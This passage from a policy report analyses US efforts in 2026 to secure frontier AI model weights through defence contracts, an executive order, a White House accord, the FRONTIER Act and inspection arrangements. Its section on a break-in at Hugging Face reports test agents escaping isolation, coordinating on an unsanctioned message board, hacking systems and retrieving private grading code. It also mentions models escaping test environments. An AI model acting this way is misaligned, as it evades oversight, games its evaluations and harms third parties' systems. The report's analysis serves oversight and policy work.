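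These proposals would increase the department's knowledge of its suppliers' defences much more than its power to demand better ones. The security guidance in the October bill is voluntary. A House amendment offered in June, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), includes guidance on vetting, access controls and monitoring for suspicious behaviour, but states that it does not require contractors to adopt any of these measures. A supplier that reported poor defences every 90 days could still remain a supplier.

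A stronger version would bar a developer from selling a model to the government until officials or approved assessors had found its security good enough. Vincent describes the October bill as requiring the department to vet its suppliers continuously, but the duties she lists are to report and certify, and they apply to companies that already have contracts. The suspended phase of CMMC would have placed this kind of condition on sales by ordinary defence suppliers, but the department gave it up because too many of them might not meet it.

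In March 2026 the General Services Administration, a civilian agency that handles much of the government's purchasing, proposed a standard clause called "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence". According to LexBlog, it would require suppliers to report incidents and take responsibility for compliance by their subcontractors and commercial vendors. Such a clause could apply to developers that sell nothing to the armed forces.

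### How much of the company a contract covers

A developer may sell the department one model while it trains others, and it may store the sold model's weights in several places. The table shows what Section 1513 would probably cover, based on its definitions.

| Asset | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model installed on the department's network | Yes | The department has acquired it |
| The same weights in the developer's commercial data centre | Probably | The definition covers the system's weights and is not limited to one copy |
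| A general model that the developer adapted into a military version | Probably | It is a component involved in developing the acquired system |
| Training code and methods | Yes, if the developer used them for the acquired system | The definition lists both |
| A model that the department uses only through an online service | Unclear | Buying access may not count as acquiring the system |
| A newer model that the developer has not sold to the department | No | The department has not acquired it |

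The commercial copy is the most important case, because guarding the department's copy does not keep the weights secret if a thief can take an identical one from the company. The section's purpose supports the broad reading, since the framework must reflect the risk of the technology "being stolen", wherever that happens. A developer could answer that the duty applies to work it does under the contract, that its other customers' servers are not part of that work, and that the requirements must be narrowly tailored. The department could avoid the dispute by stating in the contract clause that the protection covers the weights everywhere the company keeps them.

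A developer could get around even a broad clause by training or adapting a separate model for the government, keeping it in a well-guarded building and running the rest of the company as before. The general model behind the military version would probably still be covered, but its successor would not be covered until the department bought it. A foreign intelligence service would then do better to target the successor, which would be newer and less well protected.

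Covering training methods narrows this gap because developers reuse code and techniques from one model to the next. A duty to protect the methods behind an acquired model would often protect much of what goes into the next one. Crowell & Moring also expects the department's size as a buyer to influence security standards in the wider market. A company that has built a secure network for one customer may find it cheaper to move everything there than to run two networks. A company is more likely to do this with SL3 measures, such as restricted interfaces, than with an isolated network that would slow down all its researchers.

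### What happens when a developer declines the terms

Contracts bind only the developers that sign them, and the department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the best available example of what happens when the department and a frontier developer cannot agree. Anthropic wanted to restrict how the armed forces used its Claude models, particularly for some kinds of surveillance and warfare, and relations broke down early in the year. In May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX but not Anthropic, to put AI on its classified networks. In October Vincent described the dispute as unresolved.

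Losing this business did not stop Anthropic from training and releasing frontier models. A contract worth up to $200 million is about what Google reportedly spent on training its 2023 model Gemini Ultra. A company with large commercial sales would be unlikely to rebuild its data centres to keep a contract of that size. The Commerce Department's export letter in June had a much stronger effect on Anthropic.

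The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. Breaking Defense reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos even as the president's memorandum required agencies to end contracts with companies that restrict government use, and that the memorandum's waiver could allow this. Because the NSA is part of the defence department, Section 1513 would cover Mythos despite the dispute if the agency acquired it under a contract or other agreement. Anthropic would then have to meet whatever requirements the framework set for the model.

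The episode is only indirect evidence of how companies would respond to security terms in a contract. Anthropic objected on principle to certain uses of its models, but few companies would refuse on principle to guard their own weights better. They would object to the cost and the delay, which can be negotiated. A department that paid for new buildings or helped to vet staff could probably get companies to accept many security requirements.

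The department's bargaining position is weakest at the top tier. The memorandum directs agencies to bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. If the leading developers are at or just below SL3, as the security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly found, insisting on SL4 would leave the department with no frontier models to buy for some years. It would have to grant waivers, accept a plan to improve by a certain date, or lower the requirement. In July the department faced a smaller version of that choice over CMMC and kept the suppliers and suspended the inspections.

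## Federal commitments and bills in the United States, June to December 2026

A defence contract binds only a developer that chooses to sign it. Congress would have to pass a statute to make every frontier developer guard its weights, and it had not passed one by early December 2026. The administration instead arranged voluntary tests and promises. Members of Congress drafted bills, but these mostly address what a model can do and only partly address whether its developer can withstand an attacker.

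### Executive Order 14409 and voluntary testing

Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that in the spring of 2026 some administration officials publicly described their plans as an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before anyone may sell it. President Trump was due to sign an order on AI on 21 May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. PBS quoted him as saying he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead over China and other countries.

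On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs officials to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work. The director of the NSA uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They may also choose those partners together with officials.

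Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading these provisions as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only that section of the order. Congress could still create a licensing requirement, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export law to demand that Anthropic obtain a licence.

The order is about what a model can do to other people's computers. It states a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft, but no provision requires developers to protect their models' weights. The security terms in the testing scheme apply to the access developers give the government, to keep the tests from leaking a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that attackers could target federal systems that hold sensitive details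 of many models.

The administration missed an opportunity by not using the order to ask developers of covered models to show the NSA their defences as well as their models, even on a voluntary basis. A foreign intelligence service would especially want to steal a model that the NSA considers a powerful cyber weapon, and the NSA knows how such services work.

Officials had until 1 August to design the testing framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On 4 August more than ten companies sent representatives to a closed meeting about it. Officials told them that the tests would not cover models with published weights for now, and that only the companies at the meeting would learn the details, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*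 (高, 2026). The White House still had not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published threshold could help a developer train a model to score just below it. But the nuclear regulator publishes an outline of the threat while keeping the attacker's exact weapons secret. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask for the standards it used to evaluate models and to call for open rules made with Congress.

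The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, doubted that they could decline, saying that a company had no real room to refuse once the White House judged its model a security risk. OpenAI's experience supports her view. In late June, at the government's request, the company limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. However, the request concerned who could use the models, not how well OpenAI protected the weights.

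### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored. OpenAI reported that five agents also ran commands on its own research computers on 19 July and retrieved private grading code. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents, in which models got out of their test environments.

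These events shifted the debate from spies breaking into AI developers to models escaping from them. Some defences, such as an isolated network and a cap on outgoing data, would hinder both a human thief and a model trying to copy itself. Others address only one of these threats, such as vetting staff more closely to guard against spies or training models not to hack.

The incident also weakened the case for letting developers judge their own defences. A company that could not contain its own agents in a test environment would struggle to argue that it could keep out an OC4 operation, with 100 people and a year to prepare. The incident does not prove that the company's weights are poorly protected, because a developer may guard its weights much better than its test servers.

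### The White House accord of 29 September

By September the public debate was about slowing AI development. In *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Earlier that month Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

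The two-page accord has four layers, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives all their reports. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking into systems or reaching them in unintended ways.

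None of these commitments, as Mascellino reports them, addresses the theft of models. "Cybersecurity" in the accord means the harm a model could do, and the only intrusions it covers are those by the company's own model. On theft, the accord is weaker than the voluntary commitments of July 2023, in which Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI promised to limit access to unreleased weights and to run programmes against insider threats.

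The accord at first had no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
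| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline. The standards are internal, so each company could have its auditor check it against a different standard. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

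The accord could still become useful for security. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that negotiated the deadlines, so the task force's members can find out which foreign services are trying to steal weights. If the companies added protection of weights to their January standards, the auditors they are already hiring could check that protection. The companies would have to agree to this, because the accord creates no legal duty.

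### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge and divide developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tier above it in the table.

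| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an auditor every year; register |
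| Very large frontier developer | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessments |

The first tier has no minimum revenue, so from the start of training, a company with wealthy investors and nothing yet to sell would have to report a theft. It would not have to publish a framework until it had $50 million in revenue, a much lower threshold than the $500 million a year in the state laws.

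The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This works if training gets more expensive, but if better algorithms let companies train dangerous models with less computation, those models would fall outside the Act.

### The weight-security clause and the power to set minimum rules

A large developer's framework would have to describe how the company uses "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The wording resembles that of California's law, but "nonpublic" is clearer than California's "unreleased" because it plainly covers the weights of a model that customers can use but not download. Both refer to "cybersecurity", so a developer might argue that it need not describe its guards, doors or staff vetting. The clause does not cover algorithmic insights or specify an attacker.

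The bill would require the under secretary to issue regulations "establishing minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" within 180 days of enactment, covering each topic in the list, and to review them every year. California's law includes no such power. Without these minimum requirements, the clause would let a developer promise as little as it can under state law. The developer would have to publish its framework and comply with it.

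This is the bill's best legal basis for an attacker-class requirement. A modest regulation could require every framework to state which attacker class the developer's defences should stop and how the developer knows they would. A bolder one could require frameworks to contain protocols that would stop an OC3 operation, or an OC4 operation for the most dangerous models. The bill defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" to mitigate catastrophic risk, which supports the bolder regulation. Developers would reply that the list only requires "information relating to how" they do things, and that Congress would have set a level of security itself if it had wanted one. The modest regulation would probably survive in court, but the bolder one is much less certain to. Congress could resolve this by adding a sentence to the bill that authorises minimum levels of security.

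The bill's ban on false statements is weaker than California's. It covers the reports that accompany new models but not the framework, so a lie about weight security in the framework would violate the ban only if the developer repeated it in one of those reports.

### Reports of unauthorised access within 72 hours

The state laws require developers to report a theft of weights only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would remove that condition by counting any "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. The developer would have to tell the under secretary within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that the incident had happened. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

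The under secretary would have to review each of these reports and restrict them to staff who need to see them. State attorneys general could also ask to receive them. Over time, the reports would give officials their first systematic record of who gains access to model weights and how. Officials would need that record to write a realistic description of the attacker.

The definition has no minimum severity, so many trivial reports could hide the serious ones unless the under secretary explained early what counts as unauthorised. The definition also leaves out failed attempts, however sophisticated, and thefts of algorithmic insights.

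A report would contain the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, and regulations could require more information. The bill does not let the under secretary question staff or search the network after a theft. The under secretary would depend on what most developers chose to write, but could demand an extra assessment of a very large developer by a verification organisation.

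### Yearly audits and licensed verification organisations

The bill would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting a year after enactment. The audit clause closely follows the Illinois law, so a developer with a vague framework would still pass easily.

Officials would learn more than they will in Illinois. If a developer redacted anything it had to publish under this part of the bill, it would have to send the under secretary an unredacted copy. But the clause on audit reports refers to officials getting a redacted version. Congress would need to reconcile the two, because the parts of an audit that a developer most wants to redact are likely to be about its security weaknesses.

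The bill's more original idea is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor with a federal licence. An auditor checks whether a developer has kept its own promises, whereas an IVO would judge whether those promises were good enough. The IVO would assess the developer's framework, governance and handling of detected risks, and would cover models the developer uses only internally.

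An applicant for a licence would have to propose its own benchmarks and methods, show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain how it would keep up with the technology. The under secretary would approve the plan, with advice from expert panels if needed. An IVO could hire a specialist subcontractor, which would help an IVO that understood models but not espionage. The bill does not mention security clearances.

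The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the company and the under secretary simultaneously. After that the timetable is tight:

- Within 14 days the developer tells the IVO how it will carry out the recommended corrections.
- Within seven more days the IVO gives its opinion on whether these steps are adequate.
- Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer sends the under secretary a summary with that opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the assessment.

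If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to issue a supplementary report. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to monitor significant changes in risk, including after an incident such as a theft of weights.

A very large developer could be fined for refusing access or missing these reports. It is less clear whether leaving a weakness unrepaired would break the law, because the penalties apply to the duties to hire the IVO, give it access and respond to it, and the bill contains no explicit duty to fix what the IVO finds. The published summary would embarrass the company and might lead to an emergency order.

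The standard an IVO would apply is also poorly suited to security. The IVO would judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO could therefore accept SL2 for a very useful model and require SL4 for a less useful one that was equally attractive to thieves, whereas nuclear regulators do not exempt a reactor from its design basis threat just because its electricity is valuable.

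Catastrophic risk means a material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon, carrying out an act such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. As in New York's law, the definition includes risks from a model's "storage", so an IVO could examine what a thief might do with poorly guarded weights.

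IVOs do not exist yet under federal law. The duty to hire one would begin a year after the under secretary licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin. To attract applicants, the bill would protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequate, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

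### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could depend on the presence or absence of "specified safeguards or security measures". For example, the secretary could allow a company to keep using a model only while its weights stayed on an isolated network. While the order lasted, such a requirement would work much like a condition in a nuclear licence.

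The secretary would normally start with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an urgent case, the order could come first. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary would bear the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supported the order.

A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, or sooner if the secretary ruled on the hearing and did not issue a final order within seven days. A final order would require a written finding and would keep the restrictions in place for 90 days. The secretary could renew it for 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. A model could therefore be under restrictions for up to 135 days before the first renewal.

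An order would have to describe the corrective action, if any, that would remove the imminent risk, and the conditions for ending the order. The secretary would have to withdraw the order once the company met those conditions, and answer any withdrawal request within 14 days. The restrictions would also apply to modified versions of the model and, by default, to later models trained largely on its outputs or weights. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

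A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court before a final one replaced it, except by arguing that the law or the secretary's authority was unconstitutional. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review a final order, and it could overturn one only for serious faults such as arbitrary reasoning or a breach of law. The court would have to set a timetable within ten days, but the order would stay in force meanwhile unless the court decided otherwise. Appeals would go to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia.

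Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. Wilful offenders could also face up to ten years in prison.

These powers are strong, but they would be of limited help against theft. To use them over weak defences, the secretary would have to show that the model presented a present or impending catastrophic risk. Evidence that a foreign intelligence service was inside the network of a company whose model could help make a biological weapon might be enough. A finding that the company was at SL2 when it ought to be at SL4 would probably not be enough by itself, because it would not show how much harm the model could do. An order issued after the weights had been stolen could restrain the developer but not the thief.

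The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes storage, but this section would let the secretary issue an order only over development, deployment or internal use. A company that had stopped using a dangerous model but left its weights on a badly protected server could argue that the secretary had no power to issue an order against it.

An emergency order would also apply to a single developer for a short time. In 2003 the nuclear regulator used orders to raise the standard for every power plant, and the stronger requirements stayed in place. Section 8 has no equivalent, so lasting improvements across the industry would have to come from the under secretary's minimum rules.

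The section would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop an administration from improvising such restrictions under other laws. It might not have prevented the June letter to Anthropic, whose stated reason was a fear that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. Future officials could also cite espionage rather than catastrophic risk.

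### How the other proposals compare

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft already required a framework covering the cybersecurity of weights, incident reports even without proof of harm, and reviews every six months by licensed IVOs. The July bill cut the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours and added a requirement to report models that deceive their developers.

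The draft protected employees of AI companies who lawfully reported violations of federal AI law, an advantage for security that the bill lost. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone can report an incident confidentially, but an engineer who told officials about an unreported theft would need another law to protect them from being fired.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licences in 2023, introduced S.2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would have the energy department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control, and would bar companies that did not take part from deploying them. The tests would cover the model, not the company's defences. Officials could ask for the model's weights, and would then have to protect their copy at least as well as the developer protects its own. The department has long guarded nuclear secrets, so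 it is better suited than most agencies to hold a copy.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes that frontier developers assess their risks and submit to outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Like the Senate bill, the proposal is mainly about what models can do. Evaluators inside a company would at least see how staff handle the weights, although an expert in AI behaviour may not recognise a weak defence against spies. The power to block training would be the closest equivalent to a nuclear licence if the law let officials use it because of poor security.

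| Proposal | What it mainly examines | Provision for the security of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The model's ability to carry out cyber operations | None that binds the developer |
| September accord | The model's abilities and behaviour | None reported |
| Great American AI Act draft | The model's catastrophic risks, with some attention to defences | Description in the framework; assessment by IVOs |
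| FRONTIER Act | The model's catastrophic risks, with more attention to defences | Minimum rules for frameworks; reports of any unauthorised access; audits and IVOs; security terms in emergency orders |
| S.2938 | The model's dangers before deployment | None that sets a level for the developer |
| Amodei's outline | The model's dangers during training and use | Possible indirect checks by evaluators inside the company |

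A developer could satisfy every proposal in the table without showing that it could stop a stated class of attacker. A security law could still use the capability tests to identify the models that most need protection, and require a higher RAND security level for models with more dangerous results. Each level would specify the class of attacker the developer must withstand.

### Federal pre-emption of state laws

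The most disputed part of the federal bills has been pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act draft was narrower. It would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but left them free to regulate how companies offer and use AI.

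The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt state law permanently but in fewer areas. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning public disclosure of catastrophic risks, independent audits and verification, or incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill bars states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them, which suggests that it covers existing laws, though the states might argue that those laws are not "new".

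That list does not include a plain duty to protect weights. On the bill's wording, California could apparently still require developers by law to withstand an OC3 attacker. The state would find such a law very hard to enforce, because the bill would stop it from requiring outside assessments, a certificate or reports of thefts. The June draft would probably have blocked even the duty itself, since weight security is part of developing a model.

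The bill's trade of state rules for federal ones looks favourable for the security of model weights. The states would give up rules that let developers write their own security commitments and seldom require them to report a theft. In return, federal law would require developers to report all unauthorised access, set minimum rules for their frameworks and, for the largest companies, provide an assessor who could find a commitment inadequate. However, a court might strike down the federal disclosure duties, for instance on free-speech grounds, and leave the ban on state laws standing, because the bill does not make the ban depend on those duties.

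The result would also depend heavily on the under secretary, whom the secretary of commerce would appoint. A demanding official could write the first real federal standard for weight security, but one who thought AI companies should police themselves could issue minimum rules that require little, and the states would be unable to add what was missing.

### Supporters, opponents and the position in December

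Obernolte argued that his bill would protect Americans from catastrophes while giving developers "clear rules of the road". His Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin stressed that it would apply to only a handful of companies. The industry is divided. OpenAI wants federal rules to replace state rules. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, argues that differing state laws are hard to enforce and use up resources that companies could spend on safety research. Since the three state laws share most of their wording, the saving would probably be small today, but it would grow if other states wrote their own rules.

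Anthropic opposes overriding the state laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong. Google prefers that an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by government, verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia belong to an alliance that opposes early restrictions on models, and argue that published weights increase competition and help defenders. The FRONTIER Act's security clause would not conflict with that position, because it covers only weights that a developer keeps private.

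A safety group criticised the June draft for doing too little against the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill partly addressed that complaint by adding emergency orders. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules favoured by a leading company would serve that company. That is a fair worry about licensing and testing in general, but it applies less to a duty to report stolen weights, which puts very little burden on a small competitor.

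None of the bills had become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate that month, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

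*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats won the November elections and will control both chambers of Congress from January. The change could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The FRONTIER Act has Democratic sponsors and could be reintroduced quickly. But Trump could still veto it, and his administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments to legal requirements.

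## Who could inspect, and with what access and clearances

No American or European AI law in force in December 2026 gives officials the right to enter a developer's data centre and test whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights. Several public bodies and private firms could do part of that work. The American candidates include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees companies that hold classified information.

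| Body | Right to enter a developer | Staff and skills | Clearances | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None; developers invite it | Small staff, strongest on testing models | Some, for work with other agencies | Needs developers' goodwill |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | None over private networks | Large staff with the best knowledge of state attackers | Full | Uses developers' models; wants to keep attack methods secret |
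| DCSA | By agreement, at companies with a facility clearance | Inspectors for more than 10,000 sites; expert in guarding secrets, less so in AI | Full | Belongs to a department that buys AI |
| CMMC assessors | By contract | Private firms and a government team; used to checking lists | Private assessors pass a background check but get no clearance | The company pays its private assessor |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and evaluate models | More than 125 staff in 2025, mostly for other tasks | From member states; no automatic access to American secrets | A foreign authority, in American eyes |
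| UK AI Security Institute | None; developers invite it | More than 100 technical staff, strong on testing models | British | Needs developers' goodwill |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | None over AI developers | Strong on state attackers | British | Part of the intelligence agency GCHQ |
| Private auditors | By contract, sometimes because a statute makes the developer hire them | Few specialists; skills vary | None required | Often depend on the developer for fees or access |

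The bodies that know most about state attackers cannot enter a private AI company without its consent. Auditors will have access under the Illinois law, and would have it under the FRONTIER Act, but neither requires them to hold the security clearances they might need to learn about those attackers.

### What the public bodies could do

CAISI is the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. The House of Representatives' draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (June 2026) would give a centre of this kind a basis in statute. The centre would evaluate security measures against threats such as model extraction and tampering, and support voluntary standards for data-centre security. Developers could voluntarily agree to classified and unclassified tests of their models. The bill would authorise $20 million a year and up to 15 experts hired outside the normal pay rules.

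That budget is small compared with what attackers can spend. RAND assumes that a single OC4 operation, the standard work of a leading state service, has up to $10 million and 100 people, so imitating one realistically could use half the centre's annual budget. The draft also gives the centre no regulatory or enforcement authority, and it bars any government from using what a developer shares with the centre to regulate the related activity. If the centre found that a developer was at SL2, officials would have to obtain the same evidence some other way before acting on it. This restriction should make developers more willing to talk to the centre, but it means the centre could not be the inspector for a binding duty.

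The NSA could judge defences against foreign intelligence services better than any other American body. It sets security requirements for the government's national security systems, but that authority does not extend to a company's commercial network. A developer whose servers hold foreign customers' data might also hesitate to let a spy agency inspect them. If the NSA relied on a flaw for its own operations abroad, it would have a reason not to tell the developer about it.

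DCSA comes closest to an inspectorate with a right of entry. A company that holds a facility clearance signs an agreement letting DCSA review its security, and as a last resort DCSA can have the clearance withdrawn. But the reviews concern classified information, so they would normally leave out the weights of a commercial model, as would the partly suspended CMMC assessments. The defence department could have those weights covered by writing wider inspection rights into its AI contracts.

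In Europe, the AI Office can question a developer and evaluate its model, but the AI Act as adopted in 2024 gives it no power to search premises. The Commission's competition officials can search premises, and they carry out surprise inspections. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity lets national authorities inspect major cloud and data-centre operators on site. These authorities could therefore examine a European data centre that holds a copy of an American model, but neither the AI Act nor NIS2 lets European officials enter the American data centre that holds the original.

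Britain splits the relevant skills between two bodies. The AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for several years, while the National Cyber Security Centre knows how foreign intelligence services break into systems and approves private companies to test government systems. A joint team could be very capable, but it could inspect an American developer only by invitation.

### How facility and personnel clearances work

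A company can apply for a facility clearance only if a government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors it and shows that the company needs classified information for a legitimate government purpose. The company must be organised under American law, and its senior managers and security officer must obtain personal clearances. It needs separate approval to store classified documents on site.

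Under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, a developer hires and pays its own auditor, so the auditor would have no government contract and no obvious sponsor for a security clearance. A 2015 executive order offers a precedent for getting around this problem. It added a programme under the Department of Homeland Security for sharing classified threat information with companies that run critical infrastructure. Congress could extend that approach to AI auditors, or name an agency to sponsor them.

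DCSA then looks for foreign ownership, control or influence. The company fills in a form about its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income. A company with foreign links can still be cleared, but only if the government is satisfied that no foreign interest could gain access to classified information or disrupt the work. For a small stake, a board resolution that denies the investor access to classified information may be enough. A foreign-owned company may have to hand control of its cleared business to government-approved American citizens.

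These rules would affect auditors as well as developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of the company's evaluators. Accenture is incorporated in Ireland, so it has to do classified work through an American subsidiary with protections against foreign control.

The government grants personnel clearances to individuals after investigating their finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and past conduct. For top-secret access, this can take many months. Cleared people may still see only the information their job requires, and access to intelligence about another country's hacking methods often requires further approval.

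Only American citizens can hold a security clearance. The government occasionally grants a non-citizen a limited authorisation, which goes no higher than secret and covers only information that the government could release to the person's own country. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers and engineers. A cleared auditor who discovered that a foreign intelligence service could exploit a machine might be unable to explain the danger to a foreign engineer who maintains it.

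### Classified attackers and uncleared auditors

RAND publishes its attacker classes, including their team sizes and budgets. That is enough to design a fair test at SL3, since criminal gangs use techniques that commercial security firms see every week. It is much less useful at SL4, because an auditor who knows that an attacker has 100 people and $10 million still doesn't know which brands of network equipment that attacker can already control. The government may know, but it keeps the details classified because they could reveal a spy or an intercepted message.

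An auditor without a clearance would have to guess what the attacker could do, and would probably test against publicly known attacks. The auditor might then honestly certify a developer that could not withstand the attacker the rule was meant to cover. The nuclear regulator avoids this problem by sharing its non-public description of the attacker with cleared or vetted staff.

The FRONTIER Act's rules on auditors' competence and independence follow those in Illinois. Verification organisations would also have to disclose their funding and certify in each report that they were qualified. Neither set of rules requires a security clearance or any knowledge of espionage.

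The rest of the bill has no clearance requirement either. The U.S. House text refers to classified material only once, to allow a classified annex when the secretary of commerce notifies Congress of an emergency order. The under secretary could probably require clearances through the licensing rules for verification organisations, which must cover the technical qualifications of their staff, but has no obvious power to make another agency sponsor or clear those staff.

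The section on emergency orders has a related flaw. If a developer requests a hearing on a provisional order, the secretary must give it "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for classified evidence. If the order rested on intelligence that a foreign service was inside the developer's network, the secretary would have to disclose that intelligence to the company, find someone there with a clearance to receive it, or defend the order without it. Congress could fix this by allowing an unclassified summary and a private review by a judge.

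Dividing the work would also reduce the need for cleared auditors. An intelligence agency could tell uncleared testers to assume, for example, that the attacker controls a particular network card, without explaining how it knows this is possible. The testers could then find out what an attacker could do from there. Some instructions would reveal too much even without an explanation, so a small cleared team would still have to carry out the most sensitive tests.

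### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic's dealings with the evaluator METR are the best recent evidence of what an outsider can learn inside a frontier developer. METR's reviews mostly dealt with misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, and with how much AI was speeding up research. None of them tested whether a thief could reach the weights, but they still show how published evidence differs from private evidence and what happens when the company decides what the public may read.

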